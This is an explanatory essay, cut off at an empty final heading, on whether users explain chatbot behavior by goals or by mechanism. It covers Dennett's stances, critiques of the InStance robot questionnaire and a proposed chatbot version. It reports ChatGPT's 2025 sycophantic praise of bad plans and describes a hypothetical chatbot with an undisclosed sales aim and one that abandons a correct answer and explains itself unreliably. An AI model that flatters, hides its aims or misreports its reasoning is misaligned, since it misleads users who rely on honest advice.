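# How users explain chatbot behavior, by goals and beliefs or by mechanism

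## Three ways to explain what a chatbot says

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer helpfully. When a chatbot gives an unexpected answer, some users explain it by what the chatbot wants or thinks, while others point to its training data, its code or the company that built it. Psychologists have begun to measure which people use which kind of explanation, using terms borrowed from philosophy.

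In April 2025, a user told ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a joke business plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports this case and more serious ones, including one in which the same version of ChatGPT praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

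Three explanations could account for a chatbot praising a plan like that. One is that ChatGPT wanted to please the user, believed the user was hoping for encouragement, and so gave it. Another is that OpenAI had just changed the training to give more weight to answers users liked, and users like praise. A third is that the user's enthusiasm affected the numbers inside the model from which it computes its next words, making agreement more likely. All three could be true at once. They differ in what they let a person predict and in how much that person has to know beforehand.

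### Dennett's stances

The vocabulary comes from *Intentional Systems*, in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) described three strategies that somebody playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move. He called these strategies stances.

The physical stance means predicting what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what a hot burner will do to a forgotten pot. In principle it works on everything, but nobody could use it to beat a chess computer, because the machine has far too many physical details to track. In practice, people fall back on it when something breaks, as when they explain that a computer isn't responding because it isn't plugged in.

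Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics of a thing and assumes it will do what its makers built it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if the clock is faulty.

Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player who has never seen a computer's program can still work out the computer's best move, given the rules, the position and the goal of winning, and expect it to make that move. Like the design stance, this assumes that the computer works properly, but it also assumes that its design is good. Dennett thought that by 1971 the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in any other way.

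A decade later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, wrote the intentional stance out as a recipe:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it is for.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are right.

He added a working rule for beliefs, which is to assume that the thing believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. A false belief needs a separate explanation, such as a lie that somebody told it.

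In the gag gift example, ChatGPT has the user's description of the plan and has learned from a great deal of writing about business, so it ought to believe that the plan is a bad way to invest $30,000. OpenAI offers it as a helpful assistant, so it ought to want to help. The recipe therefore leads us to predict a friendly warning, but ChatGPT didn't give one.

Dennett observed in 1971 that when a prediction based on goals and beliefs fails, we rarely conclude that the other party is irrational. We first suppose that it lacked some information or that it weighs its goals differently from how we thought. A user who reasons this way about ChatGPT may decide that it recognized a joke and played along, or that it wants something other than to help, such as to be liked or to keep the conversation going. Someone on the design stance would instead suppose that the training had gone wrong. Dennett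 was writing about people and chess computers, so applying his point to chatbots is an extrapolation, but it shows how one odd reply could lead a user to suspect that a chatbot has an ulterior motive.

The recipe is easy to abuse. Dennett's example is a lectern described as believing that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wanting to stay there. The prediction that it will not move is correct but worthless, because everyone already knew that. "ChatGPT wants to please" is more useful because it implies two things a user can check, that the chatbot will also praise the next bad plan and that it will back down from a correct answer when the user objects.

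### Explaining the reply without a mind

Researchers call an explanation mentalistic if it cites goals, beliefs, plans or other mental states, and mechanistic if it doesn't. A mechanistic explanation of a chatbot usually starts with its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Then they fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Finally, they collect ratings or comparisons of the model's own answers and adjust it to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely.

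OpenAI's own explanation of the flattery concerns the final stage. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April 25 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the ratings. Users sometimes favor the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes that this addition, together with other changes in the update, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

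The usual training explanation for chatbot flattery in general, that users rewarded it, looks too simple. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured flattery and agreement in three language models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. In one test, which scores advice for such things as validating the user and accepting the user's premise, OLMo 3 scored 53% after the text-prediction stage, 84% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 88% after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine such comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A user who attributes all chatbot flattery to the thumbs-up button is therefore probably blaming the wrong stage of training, though OpenAI may still be right about its own episode, since it was explaining a sudden change in one product.

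Explanations by computation describe what happens inside the trained model. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, collected multiple-choice science questions that a model got right on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. They copied the model's internal activity from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, recovery began around layer 12, although the model does not retrieve an answer until layer 17. So the user's opinion is already present before the model retrieves an answer, and it affects what the model retrieves. The opinion gets there through a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position to another's. When Chen and colleagues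 switched those heads off, most of the agreement disappeared, and the model lost little accuracy on questions asked without the user's opinion.

That explains agreement about facts, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from praise. *Persona vectors*, from the AI company Anthropic, is more relevant to praise. It describes patterns of activity in a network that control a model's character traits, including sucking up to users. Neither study traces a reply like the one about the gag gift from start to finish.

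These explanations don't fit neatly into Dennett's stances. Attention heads that carry an opinion are functional parts, and Dennett allowed design-stance predictions at many levels, down to transistors and switches, so the work on these heads is closer to the design stance than to the physical one. But the heads came from training rather than from a designer. The training explanation doesn't fit the design stance well either, because OpenAI didn't build ChatGPT to praise bad plans. Researchers who study users mostly ignore these differences and label every explanation without mental states "mechanistic". This is convenient for a questionnaire, but it gives an engineer's answer the same label as that of somebody who thinks of a chatbot as a fancy vending machine.

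Dennett thought that a person could switch between stances at will, taking the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, base a psychological explanation on a mechanistic one. They propose that text prediction teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users are in effect talking to that character. If this is right, the way models are trained gives people a reason to think about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, and Marks and colleagues recommend that AI developers do so. Philosophers still dispute whether a model has beliefs in any fuller sense.

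### What the intentional stance leaves open

A user can take the intentional stance toward a chatbot, saying for example that ChatGPT wanted to please, without believing that ChatGPT has wants. Dennett's 1971 definition covers anything whose behavior people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) give the example of Donald Duck in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*. Viewers understand his anger at the chipmunks who are after his pancakes without supposing that an angry duck really exists.

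So people with different views can say the same sentence. One user means it literally. An engineer may use "wants" as a fair abbreviation for a state of the model that she could describe in purely computational terms. A third user is playing along, as with the duck, and a fourth has no opinion about the chatbot's mind but finds the word handy for guessing what comes next. If attributing a want to ChatGPT means believing that it has one, only the first user is doing so. If a questionnaire offers "it wanted to please" as an option, the people who choose it will include all four kinds of user. Dennett's later view, in *True Believers*, is that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. That view concerns what it takes to have beliefs, so it can't be used to work out what a particular user has in mind.

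Anthropomorphism is broader than Dennett's intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines it as attributing human-like properties, including emotions and social capacities, to non-human things. Someone who finds a chatbot warm has anthropomorphized it without predicting its behavior from its beliefs. Dennett conceded that his stance was anthropomorphizing "of a sort", but considered it conceptually innocent because it carries over only rationality, perception and action from the human case.

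A rock-paper-scissors experiment separated the belief that an opponent is human from the belief that it is playing to win. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, had 24 students play in a brain scanner against what they took to be four opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, an intelligent program that analyzed their strategy, and a program following a script. In fact a computer chose every move at random, so any difference in brain activity between opponents had to come from what the students believed about them. Regions that usually respond when people think about other minds were more active against the opponents who seemed to be playing to win, whether human or computer. Believing that the opponent was human made a difference in only some of those regions. The study was small, and brain activity is an indirect sign of what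 people are thinking.

Consciousness is a separate question, which Dennett's chess player can ignore completely. Freire and colleagues describe how psychologists distinguish agency (capacities like planning and self-control) from experience (feelings such as pain and pleasure). Someone rating a chatbot's mind, a task researchers call mind attribution, could rate it high on planning and zero on pain. Freire and colleagues also cite evidence that many users credit language models with some degree of conscious experience, and that frequent users do so more. This evidence doesn't show how the same users would explain the advice about the $30,000.

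Finally, theory of mind tests measure a skill. In the version Abu-Akel and colleagues used, participants read short stories, some about a character who holds a false belief and others about things like an out-of-date photograph, and answered a true-or-false question after each. A person can answer every question correctly and still describe ChatGPT purely as software. Researchers can also give such stories to a language model, but the score then measures the model's performance, not how users explain its behavior.

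### Hidden aims

Suppose a firm that registers new companies has a chatbot on its website and has instructed it to get visitors to sign up. A visitor describes a weak business plan, and the chatbot praises it without mentioning the instruction. This chatbot has a hidden aim, which is a goal that guides a system's behavior but is not disclosed to the user by the system. The goal can come from an instruction, as here, or from training. A system does not have to be conscious to have a hidden aim, and plain mistakes do not count as hidden aims.

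This reply could look to the visitor exactly like the one ChatGPT gave in April 2025. Whether that earlier reply also involved a hidden aim depends largely on how one explains it. If we take the intentional stance, ChatGPT had a goal of pleasing people and did not tell them about it. OpenAI attributed the reply to a badly balanced training signal, and on that explanation it is not obvious that anything in the system counts as a goal.

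The choice of explanation might therefore affect how readily users suspect concealment. A user who already explains a chatbot's behavior by its goals can easily suspect it of having an undisclosed one. But an explanation can also be very suspicious without mentioning the chatbot's mental states, as in "the company tuned it to sell me things." So people who explain chatbots mechanistically might expect just as much concealment, and blame the company for it.

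The first question is which kind of explanation people give when a chatbot surprises them. Psychologists first asked this about a humanoid robot, using a questionnaire called the InStance Test. The second question is whether people who explain a chatbot by its goals are more likely to expect that it is hiding a goal from them.

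## The robot questionnaire that measures the intentional stance

The InStance Test is about one robot, iCub, a humanoid built for research on cognitive development. Each item shows three photographs of iCub doing something, with two sentences that could explain it. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, give an example in which iCub receives three coins and looks at them, and the two explanations are that iCub thinks it deserves more or that it is counting.

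In one earlier experiment, researchers had people meet a remote-controlled chair and then asked them directly which of Dennett's stances they had taken toward it. Schellen and Wykowska object that this requires people to know something about Dennett's terms and to introspect, which is notoriously unreliable. People can answer a question about coins without knowing the terms or examining their own thinking.

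### Thirty-four scenes and a slider

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues wrote 34 of these items for *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019). iCub appears alone in 20 of them and with one or more people in 13, and the remaining item shows a human arm pointing at an object. The robot grasps, points, looks or turns its head, always with the same facial expression, so that a smile can't bias people toward a mental explanation.

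The two sentences are at opposite ends of a slider that starts in the middle, and people move it toward the sentence they find more plausible. The mentalistic sentence is on the left in half of the items and on the right in the rest. Each slider position corresponds to a number from 0 (at the mechanistic sentence) to 100 (at the mentalistic one). A person's InStance score is their average over the 34 items.

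Before collecting any data, Marchesi and colleagues tested the sentences on 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees. The volunteers saw no photographs and didn't know the sentences were about a robot, because the subject of each sentence was "Agent A". They rated every sentence from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic). The mentalistic sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanistic ones averaged 4.3, only slightly below the midpoint. The researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they then had, and 14 of the 15 problem sentences were mechanistic. They report no second round of ratings, so it is hard to know how much the rewriting helped. The coin item suggests that some of the problem remained, since a person who says that iCub is counting may well have a mental activity in mind.

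### What 106 people answered

The participants, 106 Italian speakers aged 18 to 72, took the test online. Their average InStance score was 40.73, slightly on the mechanistic side. Averages for individual scenes varied widely, from 10.07 for the most mechanistic scene to 78.16 for the most mentalistic.

Nine of the 34 scenes averaged above 50, and eight of those nine show iCub with a person. When we group the published item averages, the 13 scenes with people average about 50 and the rest about 35. Marchesi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that social and solitary scenes did not differ. They had tested whether participants who gave one social scene a higher score also tended to give the others higher scores, not whether social scenes scored higher than solitary ones.

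To find out whether the items measure one thing, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 as people's answers to different items go together more closely. It came to 0.83, which Marchesi and colleagues call high. But alpha also grows with the number of items. If *k* is the number of items and *r* the average correlation between two of them, then roughly

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

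With 34 items and an alpha of 0.83, the average correlation between items, *r*, is only about 0.13. The average over all 34 scenes is fairly dependable, but a person's answer about the coins barely predicts their answer to any other scene.

InStance scores had no reliable relation to age, gender, years of education, or scores on two tests of how well people read others' mental states. Nearly everyone did so well on those two tests, however, that a relation would have been hard to detect.

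### Two people who both score 50

Suppose that Anna and Bruno answer six items and leave the slider in these positions:

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Scene 5 | Scene 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45 | 55 | 50 | 50 | 48 | 52 | 50 |
| Bruno | 2 | 98 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Anna barely moves the slider from the middle. Bruno firmly chooses the mental explanation for three scenes and the mechanistic explanation for the other three. They get the same InStance score, although they explain the robot quite differently.

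Real answers look more like Bruno's. Marchesi and colleagues pooled the raw slider positions of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots and found more of them toward the ends than in the middle. The spread of answers to single items, across all 106 participants, also suggests polarization. The standard deviation would be about 29 if answers were spread evenly along the slider, and 50 if half were at each end. For 27 of the 34 items, it is between 34 and 42.

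People's average scores form a bell curve around 41, with a standard deviation of about 15. Most people must therefore have chosen mental explanations for some scenes and mechanical ones for others. If one group had always seen a machine and another had always seen a mind, the averages would have clustered near 0 and 100. For somebody who answers like Bruno, a score of 41 means a mental explanation for about 14 of the 34 scenes, not a 41% belief that iCub has a mind.

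To explain why people avoid the middle, Marchesi and colleagues mention the philosopher Donald Davidson's suggestion that we have many words for mindless things and for thinking ones, but may lack a way to describe anything in between.

### Comparing the average with 0 or with 50

Marchesi and colleagues wanted to know whether people ever take the intentional stance toward iCub, so they tested whether the average score differed from 0. It did (*t* = 28.80), but this test could hardly have failed. Nobody can score below 0, so the average rises above it as soon as anyone moves the slider off the mechanistic end, even by accident.

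A comparison with 50 is more informative, and the published numbers are enough to work it out. The *t* value is the distance between the average and the comparison value, divided by the standard error (the likely size of the sampling error in the average). So:

standard error = 40.73 / 28.80 ≈ 1.41

*t* against 50 = (40.73 − 50) / 1.41 ≈ −6.6

A value beyond about 2 in either direction usually counts as significant, so the lean toward mechanistic explanations is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The same calculation for the 89 people unfamiliar with robots gives −6.0.

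Still, 50 is only the midpoint between two particular sentences. *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* (Datteri, 2026) describes a scene in which iCub is playing cards and leans toward its opponent's hand while the opponent looks away. In the mentalistic sentence, iCub is trying to cheat, and in the mechanistic one, it loses its balance for a moment. Some people may choose cheating because a loss of balance is a poor explanation for such a well-timed lean. They might have chosen a better mechanistic sentence, such as one about a camera that scans nearby objects. The nine-point difference from 50 therefore reflects the wording of these 34 pairs of sentences as much as people's view of robots. The best evidence that people sometimes prefer a mental explanation is that some scenes averaged well above 50.

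Marchesi and colleagues used 50, the middle of the slider, to sort the 89 unfamiliar participants into two groups. Sixty-two scored below it and 27 above, a split too uneven to attribute to chance. They then tested whether each group's average differed from 50, and both did. This is circular, because a group made up only of people above 50 must average more than 50. The 27 "mentalistic" participants averaged 58.27, closer to the middle than the "mechanistic" group's 34.19, so calling them people who see iCub as a mind would overstate the result.

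### Cutting the test to 12 scenes

In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) gave a French version of the items to 353 people with an average age of 22. They dropped two items after 23 participants complained that they were confusing. Then they ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and kept removing items that didn't fit until 12 remained.

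The 12 items fell into two groups. The average score was 50.78 for items in which iCub interacts with a person and 30.62 for items in which it is alone. A second sample of 135 people gave nearly the same averages, 49.19 and 28.35. The two scores correlated at about 0.55 in both samples, so people who explained iCub's behavior in mental terms in the social scenes tended to do the same in the solitary ones, but far from always. In the second sample, a two-factor model fitted only slightly better than a one-factor model, so the evidence for two factors is weaker than the gap between the averages might suggest.

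Spatola and colleagues suggest that interactions are more complex than solitary actions, and that a mental explanation makes complex behavior easier to follow. Or it may simply be easier to write a convincing mentalistic sentence for a scene with a person in it, because the person gives iCub something to have thoughts about, such as an opponent to cheat or a girl who wants a ball.

The revised test seems to measure something related to anthropomorphism but distinct from it. Scores correlated between 0.17 and 0.32 with ratings of how sociable, alive and self-directed iCub looked. People with more negative attitudes toward robots generally scored lower. Scores on the social scenes also correlated with ratings of human-like traits in two other humanoid robots, NAO and Pepper, while scores on the solitary scenes hardly did.

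Spatola and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but this result should be treated with caution. In their introduction, they predict that people with a higher need for cognition will give fewer mental explanations, because they will make the effort to think of a mechanistic one. These people gave more mental explanations, yet in the discussion section the researchers present that as the result they expected.

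### Watching the robot before answering

Photographs give people little information for judging a robot. In *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) had participants watch the real iCub before answering the questionnaire. The robot sat at a laptop as if playing solitaire and occasionally glanced at videos on a second screen. In one session its eyes and head reproduced movements recorded from a person, and in the other they repeated a single pattern. After each session, participants answered half of the InStance items while a camera tracked the size of their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The researchers had usable data from 34 people.

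The average score was nearly the same after the repetitive movements (43.80) as after the human-like ones (43.44). The researchers then reduced each answer to the side of the slider it fell on, and left out the 13 people who scored close to the sample's average. In this analysis, people chose the mentalistic sentence more often after watching the human-like movements. The positive result therefore comes from coarser data and fewer people than the null result. Marchesi and colleagues think a carry-over from one session to the next may have hidden an effect on the averages.

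A stronger contrast may also be necessary. Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind* describes a later experiment by Marchesi and Wykowska's team in which the machine-like iCub ignored nearby people and beeped. People who met the more human-like version were more inclined to take the intentional stance.

The pupil data are harder to interpret. Among the nine most mechanistic participants, pupils widened more when an answer matched the behavior they had just seen, such as a mentalistic answer after the human-like session. The 12 most mentalistic participants showed no reliable pattern. Marchesi and colleagues propose that mechanistic people work harder to take account of what they saw, and that mentalistic people may have a lower need for cognition. But they didn't measure need for cognition, and when Spatola and colleagues did, they found the opposite relation.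 Nine participants are also too few to establish a difference between mechanistic and mentalistic people.

The most useful finding is that people answered fastest near the ends of the slider and slowest near the middle. A middle position therefore looks more like hesitation than a considered view that iCub is half mind and half machine. If Anna resembles these participants, she probably couldn't decide.

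### Roboticists, therapists and a lecture

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know how robots work give fewer mental explanations. In the 2019 study, the 17 participants with some familiarity averaged 36.69 and the others 41.50, a difference that could easily be chance. It also found no effect of years of education, but a 2020 study by Ghiglino and Wykowska found that people with less education were more likely to take the intentional stance.

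*Type of Education Affects Individuals' Adoption of Intentional Stance Towards Robots* (Roselli, Navare and colleagues, 2024) compared people with different training but similar years of study. Fourteen psychotherapists averaged 51.9 on the questionnaire, and 12 roboticists averaged 36.7. The gap is big, but with so few people its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 28. All 14 therapists were women, and nine of the 12 roboticists were men. Therapists also know less about robots and spend their working days thinking about what is on people's minds, and either difference could explain their scores.

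A lecture should be a cleaner test, because it changes what people know while their other traits stay the same. In *The role of prior exposure* (Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2023), Italian high school students aged 18 and 19 heard a 45-minute talk on how robots work and what they are for. They then watched two videos of the same experiment. In the first, the robot iCub seems to be watching films with a person. The second shows an experimenter operating the robot from another room. The students answered half of the InStance items before the talk and the other half after the videos.

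Scores rose, although the researchers had expected them to fall. The average went from 34.47 to 41.67 among 56 students at an art school, and from 34.97 to 41.79 among 78 students at scientific and technical schools.

The second of those averages combines two groups whose scores changed by very different amounts. The average for the 37 students whose schooling had a technical component rose from 39.77 to 53.86. The average for the other 41 of the 78 students, who attended a purely scientific school, barely changed; by subtraction, it went from about 30.6 to about 30.9.

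The design also makes it hard to attribute the change to the lecture. There was no comparison group that skipped it, and the students answered different items before and after. Roselli and colleagues don't report matching the two halves or swapping them for some students. This could matter a lot, because the scenes differ so much. Going by the 2019 item averages, a random split of the 34 scenes would give a second half that scores at least 7 points higher about one time in ten, even with no lecture. The pupil study avoided this problem by choosing halves with averages of 40.60 and 40.85. However, unequal halves can't fully explain the change, since they should have raised the science students' scores too.

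Roselli and colleagues offer two explanations for the rise in scores. One is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more after encountering them. Students who had warmed to robots might see them as more like themselves. The other is that the videos taught students to imagine a human operator behind iCub, so a sentence about what iCub wants might refer to what the operator wants. The researchers doubted this second explanation because scores rose for solitary scenes as well as social ones. But an operator in another room could also control a robot that is alone in the picture, so this result doesn't rule it out. If the students were thinking of an operator, they had understood the video correctly, and the test scored that understanding as a mental explanation of the robot.

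### The missing human and the forced choice

iCub's average of 41 would be easier to interpret if we knew the average for a person. In 2019, Marchesi and colleagues prepared a version with a human actor to measure this, but it failed. Sentences about things like calibrating motors make no sense for a human, and the actor had to copy iCub's stiff posture and blank face. Participants found the task very strange and the actor robotic. A robot without a human shape would not work as a comparison either, because many of the sentences refer to where iCub is looking.

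In an older experiment that does compare the two, Thellman and colleagues showed 90 Swedish university students eight kitchen scenes in which a character called Ellis did things like mop the floor or burn a cake. Ellis was a woman for some students and a humanoid robot for the others. Students rated how intentional the behavior was on a seven-point scale, giving the woman 4.14 and the robot 4.16. They also rated how plausible various causes were, and the ratings for woman and robot were similar in about four-fifths of the comparisons. One exception was that, when Ellis burned the cake or broke a glass, students found a conscious goal an implausible cause for both characters but somewhat less so for the robot (for the cake, 2.3 against 1.4 for the woman).

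This doesn't fill the gap in the InStance Test, because nobody offered the students a mechanical explanation such as a faulty motor. They may have accepted goals as causes of the robot's behavior partly because they had no better explanation available.

The InStance Test does offer a mechanical explanation, but people must weigh it against the mental one on a single slider, so moving toward one means moving away from the other. Yet both can be true, just as ChatGPT's praise for a bad business plan could have both a psychological explanation and one in terms of its training. Someone who accepts both explanations can only put the slider in the middle, as can someone who rejects both. Spatola and colleagues concede that the opposition between the two kinds of explanation is only an assumption.

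Marchesi, Spatola and colleagues (2021), in *Human vs Humanoid*, at least partly answer both objections. They presented one description at a time, of either a human or a robot, and asked people whether it fitted the behavior, so a person could accept both a mentalistic and a mechanistic description of the same agent. According to Roselli, Navare and colleagues, people favored mentalistic descriptions for the human and mechanistic ones for the robot. For the robot, however, they responded equally fast with either kind, which suggests that both came easily to mind.

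### Mental states without rationality

Taking the intentional stance includes expecting a thing to act rationally on the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it. Datteri argues that the InStance Test captures only the ascription, and that a person can ascribe mental states to a robot without expecting it to be rational. Even perfect sentences and a perfect control group would not solve this problem.

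His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Two people both think that it wants to recharge and believes that its charging station is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever makes most sense given that desire and belief. The other thinks it follows a fixed rule of turning toward the room where the station is. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. But if the direct way is blocked and there is another way through the hall, the first person may expect a detour, while the second may expect the robot to keep bumping into the obstacle. Both could still give the same answer on a slider between "it wants to recharge" and "its battery sensor was triggered".

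Conversely, we can say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and predict that it will do so efficiently, without assuming that it desires anything.

Datteri also doubts that the mechanistic sentences avoid attributing mental states. In one scene, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The mentalistic sentence is that iCub understood that she wanted the ball, and the mechanistic one is that it tracked her hand movements. But to track a hand, iCub needs some internal representation that changes as the hand moves, and a representation of something in the world is close to a belief about it. The pretest supports him, because the philosophy graduates rated the average mechanistic sentence close to the middle of their scale.

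His main argument is right about prediction, because every InStance item shows a completed action and nobody has to say what iCub will do next. It is less clear that the test leaves out rationality altogether. Saying that iCub leaned over in order to cheat connects a goal with an action that serves it, while saying that iCub likes round objects makes no such connection. A high score can come from either kind of mentalistic sentence, and the total doesn't show which. This matters for hidden aims, because a user who expects a system to conceal a goal is ascribing the goal to it and also predicting that it will act effectively on that goal.

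Datteri suggests modeling a better test on an experiment with one-year-olds that Gergely and colleagues published in 1995. The infants repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path to its destination. One group saw the ball go around an obstacle, while the other saw it take the same detour with the obstacle behind it, where it blocked nothing. After the researchers removed the obstacle, infants who had seen the sensible detour were more surprised when the ball curved again than when it went straight, even though they had already seen the curved path. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest way available. In a version for adults, participants might watch iCub reach around a box for a cup, then predict how it will reach once the box is gone. People who take the full intentional stance should predict a straight reach, and people who think that iCub wants the cup but is running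 through a fixed routine should predict the same curve.

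## Adapting the questionnaire to chatbots

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an InStance-style test for chatbots or language models, so there are no items, samples or validation results to compare with those for iCub. Even the shortened version in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* relies on photographs of the robot. Two 2025 studies measured related things in language models. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* surveyed U.S. adults without specialist knowledge of AI about which mental capacities language models have, and *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* used brain activity as an indirect measure. Neither study asked people to choose between explanations of something a chatbot did.

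A chatbot test should be easier to build than the robot test in some ways, though writing the explanations is hard. A transcript doesn't need an actor to imitate a robot, so researchers could give two groups the same text and tell one that a chatbot wrote the answers and the other that a human assistant did. Schellen and Wykowska criticize the robot test for covering only one type of robot and for asking about pictured behavior instead of people's own interactions. A chatbot test could use transcripts from several products, or ask users about a conversation they have just had.

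### A sample item

Consider an invented item. A user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. The user objects that the capital is Sydney. The chatbot apologizes and agrees that it is Sydney. When the user asks why it changed its answer, it replies, "I wanted to help, and you seemed sure." Here are three possible explanations:

- Mentalistic: The chatbot wanted to avoid contradicting the user.
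- Design-based: The company trained the chatbot to accept corrections from users.
- Computational: The user's objection made "Sydney" a more probable next word.

An item modeled on InStance would have a slider with the mentalistic sentence at one end and one of the other two sentences at the other.

The words "the chatbot" need some care because they can refer to different things. The LessWrong forum post *tools agents and sycophantic things* applies the intentional stance to a model during a single conversation, but mentions that one could also think of the model as a predictor, a simulator or a thread. A respondent who agrees that the chatbot wanted to avoid contradicting the user might mean the character in this conversation or the model, which holds millions of conversations at once. If they mean the model, the wish should also turn up in other people's conversations rather than end with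 this one.

### Two stances under one label

The InStance Test would count both the design-based and the computational sentence as mechanistic, because neither mentions a mental state of the chatbot. But they lead to different expectations. If the company trained the chatbot to accept corrections, the behavior serves somebody's purpose, and a user might reasonably wonder what else the company trained it to do, such as recommend the company's products. The sentence about the next word doesn't involve anybody's purpose. A study of who expects hidden aims would miss this difference if it scored both answers the same.

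Dennett's three stances can be kept apart. The study of mental capacities used a separate video for each: one about the causal mechanisms by which language models generate text, one about the tasks the models are suitable for, and one that presented them as companions with intentions.

Three options may still not be enough. In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri (2023) imagine that John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella" and gets Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". John might think that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song. Or he might think that it transcribed his request wrongly, or that it transcribed the request correctly but its web search returned the wrong song. This second kind of explanation doesn't mention beliefs or desires, but it involves internal representations of what John said, much like cognitive scientists' theories of the human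 mind. Larghi and Datteri call it "folk-cognitivist" and count it as mentalistic.

For the sample item, a folk-cognitivist explanation might be that the chatbot stored the user's objection and gave it more weight than its own earlier answer. Someone who thinks this way would have trouble with all three sentences. Larghi and Datteri suspect that ordinary people sometimes think this way, because words like "data" and "memory" are now part of everyday language, but they present no evidence of this. Before settling on the options, test writers would have to find out which explanations users give.

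### A chatbot that explains itself

iCub's face never changes, but the chatbot in the sample item gives a mentalistic explanation of its own behavior: "I wanted to help." The mentalistic sentence is close to a paraphrase of that reply. A participant could choose it the way a pupil answers a reading comprehension question, by finding the option that the text supports.

Cutting the reply from the transcript would remove the most obvious bias but also make the item less realistic, since real chatbots routinely talk about themselves in the first person. It would be better to write two versions, with and without the reply, and assign people to them at random. The difference between the groups would show how much users believe what a chatbot says about itself. In a third version, the chatbot could say that its training makes it likely to agree with users. If people's answers followed whichever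 account the chatbot gave, the test would be measuring deference to the chatbot rather than a stance users bring with them.

Such deference would often be a mistake. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that a model's explanation of its own answer can be unconnected to the process that produced the answer.

Participants may also be biased in the opposite direction. Datteri imagines a participant who wants to choose the mentalistic option but fears that the experimenter will laugh at them for being naive. This could be a bigger problem with chatbots than with iCub, because many participants will have heard people ridiculed for thinking a chatbot is conscious.

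### Mechanistic sentences that are false

Marchesi and colleagues tried to make the two sentences for each scene equally plausible and ambiguous, so that nobody would choose one for being more accurate. This makes sense for staged photographs, where the story behind the picture is made up anyway. But a chatbot's reply has real causes, and some participants will know something about them.

Suppose the mechanistic sentence in the sample item were "The chatbot searched its database again and found a different answer." A participant who knows little about chatbots might well accept it because it sounds technical. A software engineer would know that a language model usually doesn't answer by searching a database of facts, and would move the slider toward the mentalistic sentence. The engineer would then get the higher InStance score because they know more about how chatbots work.

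The design-based sentence may also be false. A company may well train a chatbot to accept corrections when the user is right, without intending it to give in when the user is wrong. The test writer couldn't simply attribute giving in to training on users' ratings either, since Yang and colleagues found that training on people's preferences often doesn't increase flattery and agreement.

The computational sentence is the most likely to be true, but only because it is so vague. Whatever a language model answers, something made those words more probable. The sentence explains little more than saying that Dennett's lectern stays where it is because it wants to. A more specific sentence would be that the user's objection affected which answer the model retrieved. Chen and colleagues found roughly this in Llama when a user suggested a wrong answer. But most participants couldn't judge whether that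 sentence is true, and it may not hold for the chatbot in the transcript.

So test writers have to choose between vague sentences that are true of every reply and specific ones that may be false. Using a model whose training is public would help, and so would asking engineers who know that model to check the sentences. Participants could also say whether they think each sentence is true, separately from how well it explains the reply.

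### Explanations that are all true

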